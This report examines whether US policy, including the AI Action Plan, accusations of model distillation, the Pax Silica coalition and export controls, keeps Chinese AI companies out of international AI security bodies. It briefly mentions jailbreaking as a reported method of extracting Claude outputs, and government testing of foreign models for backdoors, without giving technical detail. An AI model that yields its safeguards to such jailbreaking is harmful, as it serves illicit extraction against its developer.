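# US pressure to keep Chinese companies out of international AI security bodies

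## The bodies concerned and US policy towards Chinese AI companies

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have created alliances, networks and pledges to make AI systems safer and harder to misuse. The best known of these formed around the United States and its allies. Few Chinese AI companies take part, even though Chinese companies now develop some of the world's most widely used AI models.

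The administration of President Donald Trump treats AI as a race with China, has accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and has looked for ways to discourage American businesses from using their products. These policies make US pressure an obvious possible explanation for the absence of Chinese companies from AI safety bodies, but they do not show that the administration keeps them out. A company may instead be absent because its competitors founded the body, because it never asked to join, or because its own government preferred that it stay away.

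Here, an AI security body means any alliance, forum, network or pledge through which several companies or governments work on the safety or security of AI. These bodies vary widely, most importantly in who can admit or refuse members.

### Four kinds of body

Some of these bodies are coalitions of governments. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025, is a non-binding coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Governments decide who belongs to a coalition, and the founding government usually has the most influence because it writes the first text and sends the invitations. A Chinese company's position therefore depends on whether China is a member.

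Several countries run public institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and the networks these institutes form are more technical. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Governments again control entry, by naming the institutes that represent them, and companies deal with the networks mainly as developers of the models being tested.

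Company alliances choose their own members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and companies rather than governments run it. The US government can influence who joins such an alliance only through the law, persuasion, or what members expect the government to do.

Voluntary pledges are the easiest for companies to join. A government, often the host of a summit, sponsors a text and invites companies to sign, and each company decides whether to do so. Chinese companies have taken some part in these pledges. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, signed the safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul in May 2024.

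### The Chinese developers

Z.ai is one of four Chinese developers that come up repeatedly in disputes over membership. Alibaba, the technology and e-commerce giant, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes Kimi. DeepSeek is a startup that rattled US markets in 2025 with a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Lists in Washington are longer, and a report that The Washington Times (2026) described in June counted seven major developers, adding Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent.

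All four companies have released open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. An American company can therefore build on a Chinese model without dealing with the Chinese company. Anysphere, the San Francisco startup behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had built a product on a Moonshot model. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, attributes the appeal to cost and to how easily engineers can adapt a model once they have its weights. The products therefore spread freely even where Chinese and American companies do not meet, and much of US policy since 2025 concerns the products.

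### What would count as pressure

Four categories of pressure recur in the rest of the discussion. They differ in who applies the pressure and in what evidence a sceptic could reasonably ask for before accepting that it took place.

| Category | Meaning | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure | A government asks or tells a participant to exclude a company or country | A letter, cable or message containing the request, or testimony from someone who received it |
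| Membership condition | A participant may belong only if it stays out of a rival grouping or avoids certain suppliers | The wording of a charter, an invitation or an agreement |
| Legal constraint | A law or regulation makes it illegal or risky to work with a given company | The text of the rule, and a showing that it covers what the members do together |
| Anticipatory exclusion | Participants leave a company out because of how a government might react, though nobody asked them to | A participant's own account, in minutes, messages or an interview, that fear of the reaction settled the matter |

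Direct pressure is harder to document than regulations, which are public, or membership conditions, which must eventually be given in writing to those they apply to. It may happen only by telephone. Still, a single document would settle whether it occurred, and the clearest one to have come to light is a State Department draft letter to partner governments. No public record shows the administration telling a company alliance to refuse a Chinese member.

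Anticipatory exclusion is the easiest of the four categories to suspect and the hardest to prove, because it happens without anyone asking for it. A membership list with no Chinese companies is weak evidence, since one would expect the same list under any of the four categories, or if the founders did not want to share their work with competitors. However, a stated US policy of hostility towards Chinese AI companies makes anticipatory exclusion more plausible, and that policy has a fairly clear public history.

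### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The administration set out its approach in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which recommends actions for federal agencies. The last of its three parts, on diplomacy and security, starts from the premise that the United States should export its full range of AI technology, from hardware and models to applications and standards, to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", and should stop its adversaries from free-riding on American innovation.

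A passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" comes closest to addressing membership. It concerns large general-purpose organisations: the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and G20, the International Telecommunication Union, and ICANN, which coordinates internet names and numbers. The White House complained that too many of their AI initiatives favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

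This part of the plan calls for milder action than its heading suggests. The State and Commerce Departments are to use the US position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Officials can do this in bodies where a Chinese delegation is present. This part of the plan includes no instruction to seek a Chinese company's removal from a body, or to advise American companies on whom to admit to theirs.

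The White House sets firmer terms for allied governments, which it wants to adopt US export controls and not to "backfill", or sell China what American companies may not. If they backfill, the plan recommends penalizing them with secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. The State Department is to draw up a diplomatic strategy for a "global alliance" that would induce key allies to adopt matching controls. The administration also prefers agreements among a few like-minded countries to relying solely on treaty bodies open to all. This approach follows the logic of a membership condition, but it applies to governments and trade in technology, not to company alliances for AI safety.

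Under AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI, which represents the United States among testing institutes, is to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. It is also to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. These passages do not instruct CAISI to work with the developers of Chinese models.

In the same document, the White House endorsed open-weight models, writing that they could become global standards in some areas of business and research and that the government should create a supportive environment for them. It had American open models in mind. A year later, when many of the best open models were Chinese, officials who wanted restrictions and officials who wanted openness could both cite the plan.

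The plan does not bind companies or foreign governments. The US pursued its diplomatic part mostly through trade that autumn. *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*, by the law firm Mintz, describes a Commerce Department programme of 21 October 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI packages, followed five days later by trade frameworks with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. The article interprets these steps as advancing the goal of a US-led AI alliance, but adds that many of the arrangements were non-binding.

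### The distillation memo of April 2026

In 2026 the administration shifted its focus from Chinese influence in general to the specific charge that named Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission and on a huge scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers use it routinely, often on their own systems, and Anthropic itself accepts that it can be legitimate. In February OpenAI made allegations of unauthorized distillation in a letter to US lawmakers, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to The Next Web, Anthropic counted 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

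On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the president's chief science adviser, responded to the companies' complaints in a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China". Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises the alleged methods as coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the complaints.

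According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios promised that the government would share information with US AI companies about the campaigns and the actors behind them, help the private sector coordinate against the attacks, develop best practices with industry, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. These promises imposed no penalties, but they committed the government to encouraging American developers to cooperate against Chinese ones. An alliance that exists partly to detect copying by Moonshot or DeepSeek has its own reason to keep them out, even without pressure from Washington.

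A day later, according to TechRadar, the State Department sent a cable asking diplomatic staff around the world to raise concerns with their foreign counterparts about the "extraction and distillation" of US models. The cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Beijing received a separate formal message. Warning other governments about particular Chinese companies comes close to direct pressure, but the reported contents include no request to exclude those companies from any body. Governments that heard the warning may still hesitate to invite them.

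China rejected the charge at once. Liu Pengyu, spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said that China attaches great importance to intellectual property. O'Brien reported that Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry.

The account numbers make large-scale extraction credible, but they do not show how much of a given Chinese model came from it. Just Security's article favours sanctions but concedes that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the American companies that were the targets, and that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese lab's work. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology development at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation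 from ordinary requests would be like looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

### The accusation against Moonshot

The accusations became more pointed over the summer. In June Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios publicly accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) describes Fable 5 as Anthropic's most powerful model. A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

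Several outside researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) doubted the distillation claim because of the lack of evidence, and some noted technical innovations in the model. Their doubts do not clear Moonshot, since Anthropic and the government may hold account records that outsiders cannot see. But without access to any such records, a foreign institute or company deciding whether to work with Moonshot had to take the American claim largely on trust.

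Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, according to Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Sanctions would go much further than a reprimand. According to Just Security, blocking sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American companies that had built products on Chinese open-weight models. The threat is public and aimed at the Chinese companies, but any organisation with a US bank account and a Chinese partner can infer how sanctions would affect it.

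### The testing framework and the dispute behind it

About two weeks after the Moonshot affair began, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models before release. The framework stems from an executive order of 2 June 2026 and excludes open models, regardless of their country of origin. Companies can submit a model to the government, which has up to 30 days to review it for national security risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft in late July and sent edits, according to Politico reporting that Gioino cites. Officials presented the finished framework to industry at a closed meeting on 4 August.

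The framework's text is not public. In Axios' *Scoop*, people with knowledge of the meetings said that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accesses them. The framework excludes open models and explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Officials had not made clear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether they would include any foreign government.

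Trump's AI framework reportedly excludes models because they are open, not because they are Chinese, so American open models are excluded too. Kimi K3 and Qwen would not qualify even if their makers had good relations with Washington. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. He described restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing, still under negotiation.

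That fight had been going on for a year, mostly out of sight. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four proposals from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which controlled US goods, software and technology may not go without a licence.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory on threats from Chinese labs, which would in practice have discouraged American companies from using their technology.
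- The White House considered an executive order under which US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have turned its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and national security hawks had become more vocal. The release of Kimi K3 then revived the push for restrictions. The account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department replied to Axios's questions, but it is consistent with the administration's public actions before and after.

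David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, led the public objection. He wrote that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Sacks does not defend Chinese labs' conduct, and said in 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He objects to rules that would leave the market to two American companies. One of Axios's sources gave his claim some support, saying that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If that is right, some of the pressure on Chinese developers starts with American companies rather than with the government.

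Other critics thought the August framework was too soft on Chinese companies. Chan told Axios that the best open-source models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies.

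The hawks got a set of indirect measures instead of a ban. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that these were procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure campaigns aimed at American companies that use Chinese models, and called the approach "slower and more durable". This approach may matter more for AI security bodies than a ban would. Without a ban to define what is prohibited, a company facing threats has to guess, and a cautious legal department may well avoid more than any official would have asked. This is an inference from incentives. Axios's sources were talking about companies that run Chinese models, and none of them described an alliance turning a Chinese lab away.

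American developers had a new reason for caution that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide, and the government separately asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, cited both episodes in a letter attacking an "unpredictable approach" to oversight. They worried that customers would switch to Chinese models. The episodes also show that the administration will press AI companies directly, sometimes by request and without a published rule. A private request about an alliance's membership would be consistent with that behavior, but the episodes don't establish that the administration made one.

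### Warnings and the disclosure plan

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revived one of the ideas from 2025 in altered form in a joint advisory. Its title, as given by the NSA, includes thephrase "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" tactics since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They went further than Kratsios had in April, claiming in a passage quoted by CyberScoop that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

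All four developers introduced above are on that list. The advisory creates no legal duty, but it puts three security agencies on record against the companies that an AI security body would most want if it hoped to include China. A member who objected to admitting one of them could now cite the advisory.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but said China was willing to discuss the matter in the intergovernmental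 AI dialogue to which the two presidents had agreed. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also spoke of unfounded accusations and smears.

The government did not always follow its own warnings about Chinese AI. About a week after the advisory, the website of the Federal Register, where federal agencies publish proposed regulations, was offering a search tool that ran on Alibaba's Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026).

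In November, Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported the mildest proposal so far, which would require American companies that use Chinese AI models to say so on their websites. Three people described the plan, which the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed. It was meant to discourage reliance on Chinese models through a "name and shame" campaign, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

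The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Airbnb said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". It said it uses a limited number of Chinese open-source models, only through approved US-based providers and with data kept separate. The White House, the Treasury and Alibaba did not comment, and Moonshot did not immediately respond. The Chinese embassy said that politicising trade and technology would only stifle progress in AI. The Republican chairmen of two House committees had already opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI and written to Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, welcomed the disclosure idea.

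Nobody had ordered Airbnb to stop using Qwen, and the company did not say that it would. Its answer stressed how little Chinese AI it used and how far it kept its data from the developers. Airbnb was adjusting what it said in public about its Chinese connections because officials and legislators were watching. Anticipatory exclusion depends on this kind of behaviour. However, running a Chinese model on American servers is easier to defend than giving its developer a seat in a forum that exchanges security information.

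### Proposals, threats and rules in force

Reuters wrote that by November 2026 US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is a fair description of the distillation campaign, but it omits Zhipu, which the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The other three developers had been threatened with sanctions and listing but not subjected to either, and the disclosure rule was still a proposal.

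Congress was considering a more severe measure. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which entities had carried out extraction attacks on US models, and would require it to publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The president could also block an attacker's property, but would not have to. The Just Security article supports that discretion because a president who can withhold a penalty can bargain with it. After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Chan doubted that Trump would want to upset President Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing in May. If the bill became law, the public list would matter to alliances and institutes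 well before any sanctions did, because it would turn a contested accusation into an official finding about a named company.

The firmest recent measure is a Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced American chips, which was issued on 16 November 2026 and took effect immediately. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion, need additional licences case by case.

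This constraint is legally binding and carries penalties, and it hampers every Chinese developer that trains models on rented American chips. It regulates chips and the people who use them, and its reported terms don't address who may sign a safety pledge, attend a meeting of testing institutes or join a company alliance.

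## The State Department's draft letter to its AI partners

Unlike the chip rule, a State Department draft letter that Reuters reviewed in August 2026 deals with membership. The department was preparing to tell 35 governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and a competing framework led by Beijing. The Jerusalem Post ran the story on 16 August as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*.

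In the draft, officials described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" that a government could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged the recipients to "choose deliberately".

The officials did not name China, but the obvious target was WAICO, the organisation that President Xi Jinping had launched in July. A US official told Reuters that the draft was meant to make clear the administration's position that "you can't have it both ways" (Outlook Business).

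There is good evidence that the draft is real. Reuters saw it and spoke to an official about it. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". But the draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department meant to send it or whether officials might amend it first. The draft proves that officials wrote a membership condition, but not that the United States imposed one.

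The condition concerns governments and the intergovernmental organisations they join, so it is also narrower than the phrase "picking sides" suggests. The passages Reuters quoted do not mention Chinese companies, company alliances or safety pledges.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the declaration with the United States that day, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) later became the eighth and ninth members, according to the Hudson Institute (2026).

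Most of the growth came at a second summit in June 2026, where the European Commission signed for the EU. Helberg said there that the total would reach 22 that week, Jewish Insider reported in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Italy joined in July. By October the total was 25, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two totals match without Taiwan, which attended the launch as a guest.

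The December 2025 declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, is a statement of intentions in which members "encourage", "seek", "intend" and "endeavor". They want to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from mineral refining to data centres and "frontier foundation models", meaning the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. They also want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and cooperate on investment security, which usually means screening foreign investors.

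Two passages come closer to exclusion. In the first, members recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their own policies to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". In the second, they seek to build and deploy "only trusted information networks", free from such countries' control. The declaration does not define "trusted" or list the countries and entities, so each government can decide how strictly to apply these passages.

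A milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is on a Lithuanian government website. It omits the phrase "countries or entities of concern" and describes dependencies as "excessive" instead of "coercive". The complaint about overcapacity no longer attributes it to state backing, and the sentence about trusted networks no longer includes the word "only". A government that signed this version agreed to less than the original text implies.

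Neither version contains a clause about joining other organisations, so the August draft would add a condition to a declaration that governments had already signed. Officials could reply that the condition was implicit, because a government can hardly coordinate its technology controls with Washington while taking on conflicting duties to Beijing. Whether those duties would conflict depends on what the other organisation requires of its members.

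The benefits of membership are still modest. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Outlook Business. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of it Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Bean, who supports the initiative, finds few tangible results so far. Losing a place in Pax Silica would do most members little harm today, although they might fear losing future projects or goodwill in Washington.

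### The AI Opportunity Statement

The department addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of a looser document from the June summit, not only to Pax Silica members. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the document under its full title, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support regulation that favours innovation, plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and hope to ease the flow of venture capital between their countries. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together.

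The Statement does not mention China, countries of concern or rival organisations. Nor does it favour closed models over open ones, since the "trusted AI models" that signatories want to advance include both. A government could sign it and run the Chinese model Qwen in its ministries without contradicting it, unless "trusted" has a meaning not given in the text.

Press accounts sometimes merge the two groups. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) gives Pax Silica 35 members, but also reports that Bahrain signed the Statement without having been admitted to the coalition. The choice of recipients therefore matters. For a government already inside Pax Silica, the letter would be a warning that it could lose its place, while Bahrain would learn the terms of entry before deciding whether to apply.

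### Kazakhstan's double membership

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groupings, which Reuters reported had alarmed Washington. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June, and the State Department celebrated Kazakhstan as the coalition's first Central Asian member. About three weeks later, on 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other governments signed WAICO's founding agreement. The next day, at a conference in Shanghai, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general.

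Minerals are the more practical reason for concern. Pax Silica exists largely to find supplies of critical minerals outside China's control, and Kazakhstan has large reserves. Reuters wrote that the United States hoped to deny China resources for the AI race by making countries choose sides. A supplier that stays on good terms with both defeats that purpose. Other governments could also copy Kazakhstan if it faced no consequences, though that is an inference from the draft's wide list of recipients and not something the quoted officials said.

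Kazakhstan has its own reasons for wanting both. RUSI's article describes a country that depends on oil for about half its exports, hopes to make AI an export industry, and cannot produce the core technology itself. The United States supplies the most important parts:

- Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips. The first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence.
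- Firebird, an American data centre developer, signed framework agreements in June for a site at Ekibastuz. The minister says it will hold 100,000 graphics processors, at a planned cost of $10 billion.
- The two main Kazakh-language models build on weights that Meta published.

China supplies pieces of several other layers. WAICO also offers Kazakhstan a voice in making the rules, which it wants. "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," Tokayev said in Shanghai. If RUSI is right about Kazakhstan's motives, the two memberships are less "duplicative" than the State Department's draft suggests, because Kazakhstan uses one mainly to obtain technology and the other partly to gain influence.

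### What happened after August

It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. Radio Azattyk, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, wrote in *Pax Silica или WAICO* that Astana was reportedly being asked to decide. That claim relies on other reports and may come from the Reuters story, so it is weak evidence of a separate approach to the Kazakh government.

Kazakhstan did not choose between the two organisations. Its embassy in Washington did not answer Reuters in August, and RUSI still listed the country in both on 22 October. On 9 November, an opinion article in The Astana Times presented the arrangement as an asset (Kemelova, 2026, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*). Work continued on the Ekibastuz site, and in early October Firebird's Kazakh arm signed an initial agreement with two local companies to build a data centre.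 Any private pressure from Washington had produced no visible result by early November.

RUSI's October count also shows that only one Pax Silica member had joined WAICO. The draft may have deterred some governments even if the department never sent it, because Reuters had reported its contents. But most Pax Silica members are close American allies that might never have wanted to join, so the membership list alone doesn't show whether the draft had any effect.

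### The San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica took its next formal step on 15 November 2026, when Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" and some of the members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Early press counts differed. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times on the day of the signing, described a group of nine governments.

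Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives this list from the State Department, and Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, gives the same ten names with a State Department photograph. A machine-written item on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), added that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. Bureaucracy Times still listed ten signatories on 3 December.

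Kazakhstan's absence from the ten signatories is poor evidence of punishment. Nine of them are the coalition's first nine members, and the tenth is India. Italy and Greece, which have no tie to WAICO, are also absent.

The signatories went further than in 2025 on what they want to protect. They defined "sensitive technologies" to include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Their definition of "critical infrastructure" covers ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies against "undue access, influence or control", and described themselves as "aligned partners".

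The governments proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The last could become the part of Pax Silica most like a conventional AI security body, with officials from ten governments comparing threats and defences without Chinese officials present. Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration does not name China and leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. Three months after Reuters published the draft, the administration had a new text for its closest partners, and the State Department's summary of that text contains no equivalent of the August condition on rival memberships.

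### The argument over exclusive commitment

Washington's case starts from distrust of global institutions. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration opposes working through international governing bodies on AI frameworks but still talks with allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats. Helberg argued for this approach at an Atlantic Council event in June. On this view, a small group of committed partners can do things that a universal body cannot, and a member that also takes part in a Chinese-led organisation weakens the group.

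The argument is strongest where members share information that China could exploit. Governments that compare export-control enforcement, or tell each other which ports and suppliers are vulnerable, need to know that no participant owes Beijing cooperation on the same subjects. Recent events also support the concern about dependence, since China has used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in its trade dispute with the Trump administration. The argument is weaker for the Opportunity Statement, whose signatories promise little more than to be friendly to investors and have few secrets to protect under it.

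Bean gives a reason to doubt that exclusivity would serve even Washington's own goals. He thinks the United States needs its partners' minerals, factories and ports, and warns that the coalition's aims will suffer unless partners see clear benefits. A demand for loyalty requires partners to give up more to join before most of those benefits exist.

Beijing objects to the whole design. Its embassy in Washington responded to the Reuters story by complaining that trade and technology were being politicised, and later made the same complaint about the disclosure plan. After the San Francisco signing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected dividing countries by ideology or forming closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, similarly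 described an "exclusive small circle" built in the name of security. These statements fit the August draft better than the published declarations, which contain no request to stay out of anything.

Objections from partner countries are more mixed. The Philippines is a Pax Silica member, and a week before the Reuters story a columnist there wrote of a "niggling feeling" that the country was "being unnecessarily drawn into the orbit of a dominant power" (Philstar, 2026). The columnist did not want to abandon the initiative, however, and thought free countries needed to cooperate in the face of an aggressive China. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in November against the alliance and a proposed technology hub that would cover about 3,000 football fields of land, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

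The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in March that American officials worried about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology, and that the UAE was also working with China on AI. It added that American products would have to compete with homegrown ones, and advised the State Department to use deft diplomacy and avoid coercion. India and the UAE both signed in San Francisco eight months later, so ties to Chinese suppliers did not keep them out of the inner group. As far as the public record shows, the limit Washington set in August concerned membership of a rival organisation, not trade with Chinese companies.

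### How a condition on governments could reach companies

A government's promise to stay out of WAICO does not by itself stop any company from working with Alibaba or Moonshot. The condition would affect a company-run AI security body only if the government turned that promise into rules about suppliers, investors or research partners. Companies would then also have to change whom they work with and apply the same caution in the alliances they join.

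| Step | What the record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A government commits itself | Signed declarations, and a US draft that makes the commitment exclusive | Proof that the department sent the draft, or that any government accepted the condition |
| It changes its rules on suppliers and investment | Stated intentions to cooperate on investment security and use trusted networks | A national rule against Chinese AI companies that a member adopted because of Pax Silica |
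| Companies change their partners or practices | A proposal by the UAE company G42 to track American chips | A company that dropped a Chinese partner because of Pax Silica |
| An AI security body turns a Chinese company away | Nothing | A refusal that its members attribute to their governments' commitments |

G42's proposal is the closest thing to a documented effect of Pax Silica on a company. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi AI group offered a system that would continuously show where its advanced American chips were, who controlled them and what they were used for, using cryptographic tracking instead of periodic audits. Middle East AI News says the system was designed to meet Pax Silica's compliance demands, and G42 pitched it as a model for other partner countries. Pax Silica, though non-binding, had evidently given G42 a reason to volunteer controls that the declaration does not require.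 However, G42 wants American chips and would have had reason to reassure Washington even without Pax Silica. Its offer also concerned hardware, not which other developers it would meet or exchange information with.

The State Department's April 2026 cable on distillation could have offered a shorter route to national companies, because a ministry that heard its warning might pass it on to them. The cable gave American diplomats the names of three Chinese developers, but no request to exclude them has been reported. The August draft set out an exclusion without naming a company. No known document asks a foreign government to keep a particular Chinese developer out of an AI security body.

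The United States leads Pax Silica and has no part in WAICO, yet American companies such as Airbnb and Anysphere build on Chinese models. A promise by Japan or Qatar to take the same position would not necessarily stop their companies from using Chinese AI either. Washington can apply pressure more directly through export licences, as it did when Kazakhstan had to wait for one for its first supercomputer.

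## How export controls and sanctions affect membership

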